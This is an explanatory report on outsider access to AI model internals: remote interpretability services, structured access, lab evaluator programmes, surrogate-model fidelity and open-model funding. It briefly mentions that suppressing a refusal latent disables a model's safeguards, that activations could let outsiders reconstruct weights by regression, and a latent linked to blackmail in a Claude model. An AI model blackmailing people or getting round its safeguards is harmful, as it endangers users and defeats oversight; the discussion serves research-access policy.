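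An experiment may take a fraction of a second, so NDIF can keep one copy of a model loaded and run many people's requests on it. Traditional academic computing centres give each user a block of processors for a set time, so each user would have to load the model separately. Researchers can also develop an experiment on a small model on their own computer, then run nearly the same code on a large one.

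In June 2026 NDIF listed the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot". It listed Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, as "warm", which probably means the service has to load them before use. NDIF's April 2026 page *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator. On the same page, NDIF offers to load other open models on request, including checkpoints.

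Raschka calculated that DeepSeek R1, the largest language model on NDIF's June list, was 130 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out in January 2025. By that measure, it matches the best public models of September 2024. As of December 2026, researchers who can run Kimi K3.1 Pro are three months behind the frontier, while those who depend on NDIF's preloaded models are more than two years behind. They may be able to narrow the gap by requesting a newer model, if it fits on NDIF's processors.

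A European counterpart, eDIF, runs on processors at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany and also uses NNsight. In a 2025 pilot, sixteen researchers tried it on models ranging from GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. They could patch and record activations, but activation data downloaded slowly and some experiments stopped partway through.

Slow downloads are a serious problem for training dictionaries but matter little for patching. Llama 3.1 405B has 16,384 activations per token at each layer, so the activations for 500 million tokens from one layer would fill about 16 terabytes. A researcher would do better to train the dictionary on the machines that host the model, but this would occupy shared processors for hours or days.

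Remote services can't supply anything the developer withheld. They host models with public weights, so a study of Llama on NDIF has the same gaps in training data and checkpoints as a study on the researcher's own machine. Users also depend on the host to keep a model running. Jetstream, a US academic cloud that offers researchers text from hosted models, removed DeepSeek R1 in May 2026 and Llama 4 Scout in October, according to its *Inference Service Overview*. Its current list includes gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. The removed models can still be downloaded, unlike a closed model that its developer has retired, but a group without the hardware to run them may have to abandon the experiment.

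### Structured access to closed models

The same technique could work for closed models. In structured access, a developer keeps the weights and lets approved outsiders run a defined set of operations on the model. For example, Anthropic could let a university group strengthen the latent that the company linked to blackmail in Claude Haiku 4.5 and observe the results, without giving the group the model or the dictionary.

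Bucknall and Trager's 2023 study was meant to help developers design such services. It sorts access into five groups: sampling from the model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and obtaining information such as its training data. A chart matches these groups to research on evaluation, alignment, robustness and interpretability. Evaluators preferred to fine-tune the model for their task before testing it. Interpretability research often requires access to internals, and some researchers also needed families of models that differed systematically, such as in size.

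Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs", programming interfaces with more functions than the commercial ones. The core features were:

- more information about the model, its fine-tuning and its training data
- output scores and a choice of sampling methods
- stable versions that stay available after newer ones come out
- fine-tuning, with details of the method
- access to families of related models

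These recommendations don't cover activations or gradients, so a developer could adopt all of them and still leave outsiders unable to patch activations. Bucknall and Trager expected access to internals to become more important if interpretability produced reliable, standard ways to evaluate models. That condition is only partly met, since even Anthropic doesn't yet treat its newer tools as its main safeguard.

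### What labs allowed in 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This was the first step in its plan to bring in outside evaluators. It was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face and others.

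According to Syzov, the METR team's six members received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove information in certain categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

Even narrow categories of protected information can cover a lot of evidence. In November, METR published its findings on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR added that much of the removed evidence had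 several plausible interpretations, so readers can't check whether they would have reached the same conclusions.

Terms that forbid publishing details of a model's architecture would directly affect university interpretability research. A paper about a circuit normally includes architectural details such as the layers and attention heads involved. Without them, other researchers would have trouble repeating or criticising the work.

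Most of the other arrangements give outsiders a less restricted version of a model to prompt. Commenters on *Model access for third-parties* mentioned several from mid-2026. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards for pre-release tests. Security researchers could apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber or Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relax some restrictions on security work. The commenters knew of no similar programme for research on AI itself, and one reported that Apollo Research didn't have a version of Claude Fable without its restrictions on such research.

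Another commenter distinguished between using a model to do research and studying the model itself. Outsiders using a model mainly need a capable one that doesn't refuse their requests, while those studying it need things like fine-tuning and access to internals. The cyber programmes support research that uses a model. None of the arrangements lets an ordinary university group submit an activation-patching experiment.

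Informal access may also have become harder to get. One forum commenter recalled that OpenAI used to give the base version of GPT-4 fairly freely to outsiders who sent a message. Other commenters thought that access to unreleased models might now require government approval. These personal recollections and impressions are weak evidence of a general trend.

### Why labs refuse, and the proposed answers

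The most serious worry is that access to activations could help someone steal a model's weights, which a lab can't take back once they've been copied. If outsiders can read the inputs and outputs of a linear part of the network for enough examples, they can calculate that part's weights by ordinary regression.

Bau's answer is to limit how much data can leave the service. Most legitimate experiments return very little data, such as the two scores in the patching example, but calculating the weights from activations requires about as much data as the weights themselves. If all users together could download 10 gigabytes a day, extracting 1.4 terabytes would take about 140 days, which should give the host time to notice.

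A download limit gives trade secrets much less protection. One list of activations reveals the width of a layer, and a successful request for layer 60 confirms that the model has at least 60 layers. Bau suggests that a neutral organisation host closed models, so that neither the developers nor the researchers have to trust a competitor. This would protect researchers' ideas from the lab, but the lab would have to give its weights to someone else, and users could still learn about the architecture from their results. A lab could instead let researchers submit experiments in general terms, such as "find the direction that best predicts refusal", and return only the effect on the model's answers. That would hide the architecture but make the results harder to interpret.

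Misuse is difficult to prevent because some standard experiments can also disable safeguards. Suppressing a refusal latent tests whether it causes refusals, and if it does, the model will then answer harmful requests. A lab could reduce this risk by admitting only vetted researchers, recording their experiments and returning measurements instead of the model's full answers. The cyber programmes suggest that labs will accept vetting when they see a benefit in outside work. Anthropic cites misuse and commercial sensitivity as its reasons for sharing some information with evaluators but not with the public.

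Providing access would also be expensive for a lab, which would need engineers to build and secure the service, and processors that could otherwise serve paying customers. *Model access for third-parties* proposes that labs charge outsiders for computing at cost, and expects philanthropic funders to cover much of the bill. Well-funded safety organisations could more realistically pay these charges than a typical university department, which would probably need a subsidy.

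One commenter expects the engineering to become cheaper for labs in any case. In this view, labs will want to rely less on trusting every employee as models become more powerful, so they will need internal interfaces that are hard to misuse or steal from. They could then open the same interfaces to outsiders at little extra cost. This is plausible, but the interfaces wouldn't provide the stable versions that Bucknall and Trager asked for. A second university could repeat an experiment two years later only if the lab kept running an old model that most of its customers had long since stopped using.

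## Whether findings on open models hold for closed ones

Most people who use AI systems use closed models, so researchers who study an open model often hope to learn about closed ones too. An open model studied in place of a closed one is called a surrogate model. Similar benchmark scores don't show that the two models work the same way inside.

### The inference and its premises

The usual reasoning is simple. Researchers find that an open model does a task by a certain mechanism. A closed model does the same task, so it probably has the same mechanism. This inference needs four premises:

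1. The open model really uses the mechanism, and the finding isn't a product of the method or the choice of prompts.
2. The closed model gives similar answers to the same inputs.
3. Models that give similar answers on this task usually produce them by the same mechanism.
4. The two models don't differ in a way that changes the mechanism, such as in their architecture, their post-training or how they divide text into tokens.

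Researchers can test the first premise on the open model and the second by prompting the closed one. To test the fourth, they need details that the closed model's developer may keep secret.

The third is the most doubtful, because a task can have several solutions. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, cite an example from very small models. One-layer transformers can learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, by at least two algorithms, called the Clock and the Pizza. An outsider who saw only correct answers couldn't tell which one a model had learned.

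### Log-odds and attributions

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how well open models can stand in for closed ones. The team works at Meta, which develops Llama. It gave the models questions with a fixed set of answers and looked at the probability of each answer. For a true-or-false question, the log-odds are

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false).

Some closed models' interfaces report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which is enough to calculate ℓ. The logarithm of a token's probability is its logit, z, minus the logarithm of the sum of e^z over the whole vocabulary. An outsider can't calculate the sum, because the interface leaves out most of the vocabulary, and so can't recover either logit. But the same sum appears in both terms and cancels:

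ℓ = z_true − z_false.

The log-odds are exactly the difference between two of the model's internal values. In an open model, researchers can compute the same number by multiplying the final activations by the direction that separates "true" from "false".

To measure how much a sentence matters, the team removed it from the prompt and recalculated the log-odds. The sentence's attribution is the original log-odds minus the new log-odds.

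Suppose two models are given this passage and asked whether it is true that lorries use the bridge: "The bridge opened in 1931. Lorries may cross it at any hour. Each lorry pays a toll." Both models give "true" a probability of 90% and "false" a probability of 9%, so their log-odds are log(0.90/0.09) = log 10 = 2.30.

| Sentence removed | Model A: ratio of "true" to "false" | Model A: attribution | Model B: ratio of "true" to "false" | Model B: attribution |
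|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | | 10 | |
| First | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 1.61 | 8 | 0.22 |
| Third | 8 | 0.22 | 2 | 1.61 |

Removing the second sentence lowers Model A's log-odds from 2.30 to log 2 = 0.69, so that sentence's attribution is 1.61. Both models give the same answer, but Model A depends mainly on the second sentence and Model B on the third.

Chlenski and colleagues measure agreement by r², the squared correlation between two models' values. It is 1 if the values lie on a straight line when plotted against each other and 0 if they have no linear relationship. For the two lists of attributions in the table, r² is only 0.07.

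Prediction fidelity is the r² between two models' log-odds over all the questions, and attribution fidelity is the r² between their attributions over all the removed sentences. For open models, the team also compared internals. An attribution is the product of three quantities,

Δℓ = ‖Δx‖ × ‖v‖ × cos θ,

where Δx is the change in the final activations when the sentence disappears, v is the direction that separates the two answers, and θ is the angle between them. Two models can therefore agree on how far a sentence moves the activations but disagree on whether it moves them towards "true". The team also compared attention patterns, which record how much each model draws on each part of the prompt, and checked whether one model's internals predict another's attributions.

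### What the comparison found

The study covers eleven models from four families. The team ran five of them itself: four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. It reached the other six through APIs and treated them as closed. Only three are actually closed: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The other three are larger Llama models with public weights, which the team lacked the computing capacity to run. Half of the 30 "open–closed" pairs therefore have a Llama model on the closed side.

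The main benchmark was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. The team removed the sentences in the passages, questions and instructions one at a time, 27,516 in all. The table gives the median r² over pairs of models.

| What the team compared on BoolQ | Two open models | An open and a "closed" model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.650 | 0.669 |
| Which sentences matter (attributions) | 0.399 | 0.404 |
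| Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 | No access |
| Size of the change in activations | 0.843 | No access |
| Direction of the change relative to the answer | 0.201 | No access |
| One model's attention with the other's attributions | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Results from the open models match each other no more closely than they match results from the closed models. On this evidence, applying a finding about Llama to GPT-4o is about as risky as applying it to Qwen. The risk comes from differences between models in general, so researchers without access to a closed model can estimate some of it by repeating a study on several open model families.

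The attention results suggest that similar internals are not proof of a shared mechanism. The models attended to the same parts of the prompt, but one model's attention was almost no help in predicting whether a sentence would push another model's answer towards "true" or "false". It was a little better at predicting the size of the effect, explaining 12% to 14% of the variation among passage sentences. For the same sentences, the size of the change in an open model's activations was a more useful signal, explaining 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions.

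An attribution fidelity of 0.4 is moderate. When the team shuffled attributions among sentences with the same role and position, in cases where the two models gave the same pair of answers, the median r² was 0.175. Repeated runs of the same model showed that agreement could still reach at least 0.913 despite random variation in the hosted models' output. The two models therefore share some sensitivity to the sentences' content but are far from interchangeable.

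Much of the gap between 0.669 and 0.404 comes from pooling true and false statements, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that models agree on answers but not on reasons. If both models are good at the task, their log-odds are high for true statements and low for false ones, which produces a strong correlation even if their levels of confidence are otherwise unrelated. Attributions are differences between log-odds values, and the subtraction removes most of this effect. Among true statements, the median r² for open–closed pairs was 0.429 on predictions and 0.388 on attributions. When the team kept only the true statements that both models judged correctly, the median was higher on attributions (0.533) than on predictions (0.188).

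When the team removed single words instead of sentences, the median attribution fidelity between open and closed models fell to 0.130. It was also lower on the three other benchmarks. On WinoGrande, in which the model picks the word that fits a gap, it was 0.128. The other two were ANLI, in which the model judges whether a statement follows from a text, and RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. Both have more than two possible answers, so the team used a related measure whose values aren't directly comparable.

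### When a surrogate is reliable

These medians don't show the large differences between questions. In a case study, Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o and checked how often the same sentence in a passage most influenced both models' answers. They ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence, which they could calculate without GPT-4o. The most influential sentence was the same for both models on 82% of the top third of questions and 47% of the rest. In the top third, a sentence picked at random would match GPT-4o's most influential one 29% of the time, and the sentence sharing the most words with the question would match it 63% of the time.

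A researcher can therefore tell in advance where this surrogate is likely to work. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict this, because a model can be confident without depending on any one sentence.

Surrogates did badly on mistakes they didn't share. When a closed model gave a wrong answer and Qwen a right one, the most important sentence matched only 40% to 49% of the time, even on the top third of questions. When both gave the same wrong answer, it matched 66% to 80% of the time. The low match on unshared mistakes seriously limits the use of surrogates in safety research, which often starts from a product's mistakes.

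Changing the system prompt, the instructions given to a model at the start, also affected models differently. The team tried ten alternative prompts on 400 questions from the hardest part of ANLI. The new prompts made the models' predictions more similar, but the shifts they caused were only weakly correlated between models, with an average r² of 0.092. Even between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both from OpenAI, the r² was only 0.095, although their predictions had an r² of 0.84.

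The study covers only tasks with a fixed set of answers, while most people use language models to write open-ended text. It also excludes Claude and GPT-5, because their interfaces returned no token probabilities. Some later GPT-5 models return up to five, but this may not be enough, since the study's hosted models returned 19 and one of the two answers was still missing for about 15% of GPT-4.1's removed sentences. An answer is missing when the model is nearly certain of the other one, so the cases that drop out are those where the model is most confident.

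The study also couldn't look for a circuit in a closed model. It tests the second premise directly and provides indirect evidence on the third. Two models that depend on different sentences probably process the passage differently, but two that depend on the same sentence could still use different mechanisms.

### Representations that many models share

Models from different developers often represent simple concepts in similar ways. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the values that models assign to the numbers 0 to 999 before the first layer processes them. In every model studied, these values had patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The models included GPT-2, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3, hybrids such as Kimi-Linear, and even lists of word representations that predate transformers.

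This is weaker support for the third premise than it looks, because the same pattern appears in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Fu and colleagues therefore tested whether a linear probe could predict a number's last digit from the representation. They trained three kinds of model, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on the transformer and 78 on a model with Gated DeltaNet layers, the type used in Olmicro. On an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, it did no better than guessing, although the LSTM's ten-number pattern was stronger than the transformer's.

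A repeating pattern means that the average representation of numbers ending in 3 differs from the average for numbers ending in 4. A linear probe works only if the representations of individual numbers also stay close to their group's average. In the LSTM, the representations were so spread out that the groups overlapped. When the team replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same, the transformer still developed the pattern, but the probe could no longer read the digits.

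The same pattern may therefore serve different functions in different models. Still, Fu and colleagues found near-perfect probe results in released models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, so a closed transformer trained on similar text probably also represents last digits in a usable form.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports broader similarities. It uses small networks called adapters to connect each model's activations to a common space, where a single sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents describes four models. The autoencoder activates 32 latents at a time. When two models processed the same input, about 24 of the 32 were the same, or about 60% of all the latents active in either model. The overlap was just as high for OLMo, even though the autoencoder was not trained on it. One latent responded to nationalities in every model.

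The adapters may account for some of this agreement, since their purpose is to make different models comparable. The result shows that researchers can translate much of what one model represents into another model's terms, but not that the two models compute anything in the same way. All five models were open to the researchers, because training an adapter requires access to a model's activations.

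Outsiders have also applied labs' methods to open models. Neuronpedia hosts work by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode that replicates and extends Anthropic's circuit tracing. This work mainly supports the first premise, by checking that the method finds real mechanisms. To learn whether a closed model and an open one share a mechanism, researchers have to study the same task in both.

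### Addition in open models

Addition is one of the few tasks for which such a comparison exists. Kantamneni and Tegmark, at MIT, tested GPT-J (an older model with 6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

They found that the models represent a number a as a point on a kind of helix. Nine values describe its position: a itself, and the pair

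cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for each period T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair is like the hand of a clock with T positions. On the dial with ten positions, the hand shows the last digit.

To check that GPT-J uses this structure, the team gave it one problem and patched in activations for the first number of another. This raised the logit of the other problem's answer by 8.34. Patching in activations rebuilt from the nine helix values raised it by 7.21, while using a polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09.

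Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by a version of the Clock algorithm, which turns each hand from the first number by the amount of the second. For 36 + 59, the dials would read:

| Positions on the dial | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two numbers' helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into logits for the answer. The team couldn't isolate the step in which the MLPs combine the two helices.

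The account fits some open models less well than others. The helix for the sum had less influence on the answer in Llama than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's gated MLPs are the reason. They also point out that Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into single digits, so it needs extra steps to combine them.

### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic studied the same kind of problem in a closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how the model calculates 36 + 59, and found two main paths that work in parallel to produce 95. In the first, which estimates the size of the answer, latents for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a latent for a sum near 92. In the second, which finds the last digit, a latent that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to latents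 for a sum ending in 5.

The team tested this by suppressing latents. When it suppressed those for the first number's last digit, Claude answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. When it suppressed those for the second number's last digit, Claude answered 91. The same logic would give 92, so the pattern isn't exact. A much smaller 18-layer model at Anthropic had the same overall structure.

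Haiku also uses these latents outside explicit sums. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found the latent for 6 + 9 active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When they replaced the latent with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

An open model reuses addition in a similar way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B works with hours, days and months. Asked for the month six months after August, for example, the model would first add 8 and 6 in ordinary base 10 and then convert 14 to the second month, February. The paper traces part of this process to 28 neurons, but says the same mechanism may not exist in other models.

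### Whether the model or the method explains the difference

Both studies of addition found that models work out the last digit and the size of the answer in parallel, then combine them. Neither found the method taught in school, adding each column in turn and carrying tens, though Haiku described that method when asked. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the calculation as a single geometric procedure, while Ameisen and colleagues describe it as many rules of thumb.

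A third study helps to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) analysed individual neurons in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two of the models in the Clock study, and in Llama 3 8B and 70B. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics". One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for example, activates when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. In that model, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to get most answers right, and 91% of the most important neurons fitted one of the simple patterns the team had listed.

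| Models | Fitting a geometric shape to the activations | Examining neurons or latents one by one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models | Helix and Clock algorithm | Bag of heuristics |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not tested in these studies | Rules of thumb for size and last digit |

The differences between accounts seem to come mostly from the method, since the account changes when a different method is used on nearly the same models but stays much the same when a similar method is used on Claude instead of an open model.

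The two descriptions may fit the same neurons. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is a heuristic, but we would expect the same response from a neuron that reads the dial with ten positions. Kantamneni and Tegmark recovered about 75% of the performance of GPT-J's important neurons by describing each one in terms of the helix. Ameisen and colleagues call the two studies complementary and found latents with response patterns similar to those of the neurons. They also found some that don't fit the helix, such as latents for sums beginning with 9. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) shows that researchers studying only open models were also divided between algorithms and heuristics, so the disagreement didn't begin with research on Claude.

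The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Ameisen and colleagues deliberately plotted their latents the same way Nikankin and colleagues had plotted neurons, which made it easier to find the same kinds of rule. Second, none of these studies fills the empty cell in the table. Anthropic could test fairly directly whether the Clock account holds for a closed model by fitting a helix to Haiku's activations and patching it in, but outsiders can't run that experiment.

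Addition may also be an unusually favourable case. It has one correct answer, and simple sums are common in every developer's training text. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Mechanisms that are easy to trace in both open and closed models may also be the most likely to match.

### Which findings carry over best

Findings about how models represent simple, common concepts, and broadly how they do simple tasks, are the safest to extend to closed models. For numbers and addition, the evidence covers several open families and at least one commercial closed model, so a university group could reasonably expect a closed model to handle the last digit of a sum separately from the sum's size. Outside arithmetic, a finding is more likely to extend to closed models if the mechanism appears in several families with different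 architectures and training data.

Details about particular components carry over poorly to closed models. The finding that layers 14 to 18 build the sum applies only to GPT-J, and even within one Pythia model, the heads that perform a function can change during training. Claims about which part of a prompt matters carry over moderately well. They are fairly reliable when the surrogate's answer depends on one clear statement in the text, and much less reliable when the evidence is spread out or missing. Researchers can test these claims directly if the closed model returns token probabilities.

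Findings about refusal, flattery and other results of post-training need the most caution, because each company uses its own data and methods for that stage. Chlenski and colleagues didn't test these behaviours, but their models reacted differently to new instructions, which suggests that such findings may not hold for closed models. There is also little reason to think that an open model's mistake has the same cause as a closed model's unless both make the same mistake.

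Criticisms of research methods don't depend in the same way on open models being good stand-ins for closed ones. For example, Korznikov and colleagues got their results with partly random dictionaries on open models, but a lab that relies on interpretability scores for its closed models would need further evidence that the scores are more meaningful there.

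## Who pays for open models and how secure the supply is

Researchers can download open models for free, but developers spend millions of dollars training the larger ones. Volunteers can keep an open-source program going by contributing their time, but training a model also takes a great deal of hardware and electricity, as Artzi points out. Each new generation of models therefore needs a funder with a reason to pay for the training and release the models for free.

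### Why suppliers release models

| Supplier | Examples | Main reason to release models | What could end the releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | Ai2, EleutherAI | Open research is their mission | A donor leaves or changes priorities |
| Chip makers | Nvidia | More models in use means more demand for processors | New management or a need to cut costs |
| Cloud companies | Amazon, Alibaba | Customers rent computers to run the models | Selling access to the model becomes more profitable |
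| Social media companies | Meta | An open model reduces dependence on competitors | The company decides to compete with its best model |
| Chinese start-ups | Moonshot AI, DeepSeek | Attention abroad, and possibly state support | A change of policy in Beijing or Washington |
| Governments | Switzerland, the United States | Research and independence from foreign companies | A budget cut or new security rules |

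The motives of the Chinese labs are the hardest to judge. Artzi suspects that industrial policy explains much of their rise, but says outsiders can't tell how much the labs depend on state subsidies. If they rely heavily on subsidies, a change of policy could end the releases even if the models are popular. Artzi thinks China has the discipline and resources to keep paying.

Developers of closed models may also have paid part of the cost of open ones. American labs have accused Chinese developers of distillation, which here means training models on the answers of closed ones. Artzi notes that people who have looked into the accusations disagree about them. If they are true and the labs found a way to stop the distillation, those open models would become more expensive to make.

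Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo at Ai2, told Turing Post that the next one to three years would show how funding for open models develops in the US and China. He suspected that American developers could raise more money, but he couldn't fully explain why Chinese models were so close to the frontier.

### Ai2's funding and the departures of 2026

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 in 2014, and his company and later his estate paid for it. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia awarded the institute $152 million over five years for a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), Nvidia's share is $77 million, which leaves $75 million from the NSF. Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, reported that Ai2 would use the money mainly for computing to train larger open models.

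The award comes to about $30 million a year. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of the computing in a training project goes to exploratory work and 18% to the final model. The final run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model cost about $2.75 million, so if the same split applied, the whole project would have cost about $15 million. A year of the award would pay for two such projects, but the award also has to cover image and video models and tools for scientists.

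Ai2's main funder was changing at the same time. The Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen had planned before his death, launched publicly in August 2025. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that the fund was replacing Ai2's overall annual budget with grants for individual proposals. They expected it to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The fund replied that Ai2's mission had not changed and that the fund was still developing its own strategies. Ai2's programmes for 2026 were already fully funded.

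On 12 March 2026 Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work at the frontier of large-scale AI, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of donations. Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi, Ai2 chief operating officer Sophie Lebrecht, and research leaders Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi had helped lead OLMo and the NSF-Nvidia project.

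By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 employees at Microsoft, including Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld and other core members of the OLMo team. They joined the group that develops Microsoft's own advanced models. Ai2, which had about 200 employees, called this a small number of departures. Ten people were only about 5% of the staff, but they took with them much of the institute's experience of training large models.

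Lambert also left in 2026. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he describes Ai2's best work as research infrastructure and recalls meeting many graduate students at one university who were building on Olmo. He is optimistic about the institute but not about the field. He thinks fully open post-training methods are as far behind the leading labs as they have ever been, and are falling further behind. This gap matters for research on refusal, flattery and reasoning.

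### Whether Ai2 will train another large model

Hilf's remarks, the fund's preferences and the departures gave outsiders reason to doubt that Ai2 would train another large model from scratch. But Hilf said in March that work on OLMo would continue, and on 7 May the institute announced that the first computers from the NSF and Nvidia award were running. They use Nvidia's B300 processors and are in a data centre near Austin, Texas, as GeekWire also reported. Iz Beltagy, an original member of the OLMo team who had returned to lead its research, listed "scaled pretraining" among the team's plans.

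In October Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models. This suggests that Ai2 does not plan to train only small models, although other groups can use the software too.

Neither Beltagy's statement nor the software release included a size or date for the next large model. Ai2's monthly highlights since April include a web-browsing agent and models for robots. Its latest language models are small. Olmicro models have at most 2.7 billion parameters, and the research agent in *Introducing DR Tulu 2* has 4 billion. The largest Olmo models are still those from 2025.

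Hardware probably isn't the main obstacle to another model of that size. The largest Olmicro model took about a week on 16 machines with eight B300s each. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so for a 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens, compared with Olmicro's 5.27 trillion, the ratio is

(32 × 5.5) / (2.7 × 5.27) ≈ 12.

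At the same efficiency, the same machines would need about 12 weeks, plus time for experiments and post-training. A model ten times as large, trained on the same amount of text, would take more than two years. Ai2 can therefore plausibly replace Olmo 3 with a better model of similar size, but has no obvious way to catch up with Kimi.

The Olmo team is also asking scientists in other fields what they need from future models. This shouldn't harm interpretability research as long as Ai2 keeps publishing the data and checkpoints. Ai2 restated its commitment to openness on 30 November. The greater risk comes after 2026, when the fund's new process may determine how many people Ai2 can employ to use its computers.

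### Meta after Llama

Meta first offered Llama in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. From Llama 2 onwards, anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download the models. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that the company didn't make its money by selling access to models, so publishing them cost it little revenue. He also wanted to avoid building Meta's products on a competitor's closed system.

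A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence lab, without releasing the weights.

Zuckerberg's 2024 argument depended on Meta having little to gain from keeping a model private, and that became less true as the company spent more on competing with OpenAI and Google. Researchers can still use the old Llama models, and many do. But Llama 3.1 8B, the model used for Llama Scope and much of Goodfire's work on preference data, is now more than two years old.

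### Nvidia and Nemotron

Nvidia sells the processors that most developers use, so it benefits when more people train and run models. International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, gave this reason in August 2026, saying that free AI would increase demand for chips. Lambert's *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026) adds a defensive motive. If a few large companies dominated AI, they could design their own chips and buy fewer of Nvidia's.

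Nvidia's Nemotron language models come with more supporting material than Llama or Qwen. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) lists datasets and training recipes alongside the models. For Nemotron 3, Nvidia promised to publish all the training data it had the right to redistribute. This puts Nemotron between an open-weight model and a fully open one. Researchers can search the published data for the source of an answer, but if they find nothing, the source may be in the data Nvidia couldn't publish.

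Nvidia designs most of these releases for people who want to build with a model. In November 2026 it introduced Nemotron for Science, which combines a Nemotron model with a chemistry dataset and instructions for further training. An interpretability group could train the model on the dataset and compare the model before and after.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026. Nvidia announced the resignation that day and appointed its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns, board of directors announce* reported that the board had been preparing to remove Huang during an investigation into a personal relationship.

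Lambert called Huang's resignation a major setback for American open models. Nvidia still has the same financial reasons to support them, but Lambert saw that support as one of Huang's personal bets and thought the generous funding would very likely end. The Financial Times also said Huang's exit could weaken open models and help OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

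On 17 November Kress told financial analysts that Nvidia remained committed to open models, according to *英伟达最新表态* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT168. On 1 December Nvidia said the first Nemotron 4 model would come out in early 2027. These statements are decent evidence that Nvidia will finish the models it had already planned, but weaker evidence about Lambert's main worry, the money that Huang had been giving to the rest of the field.

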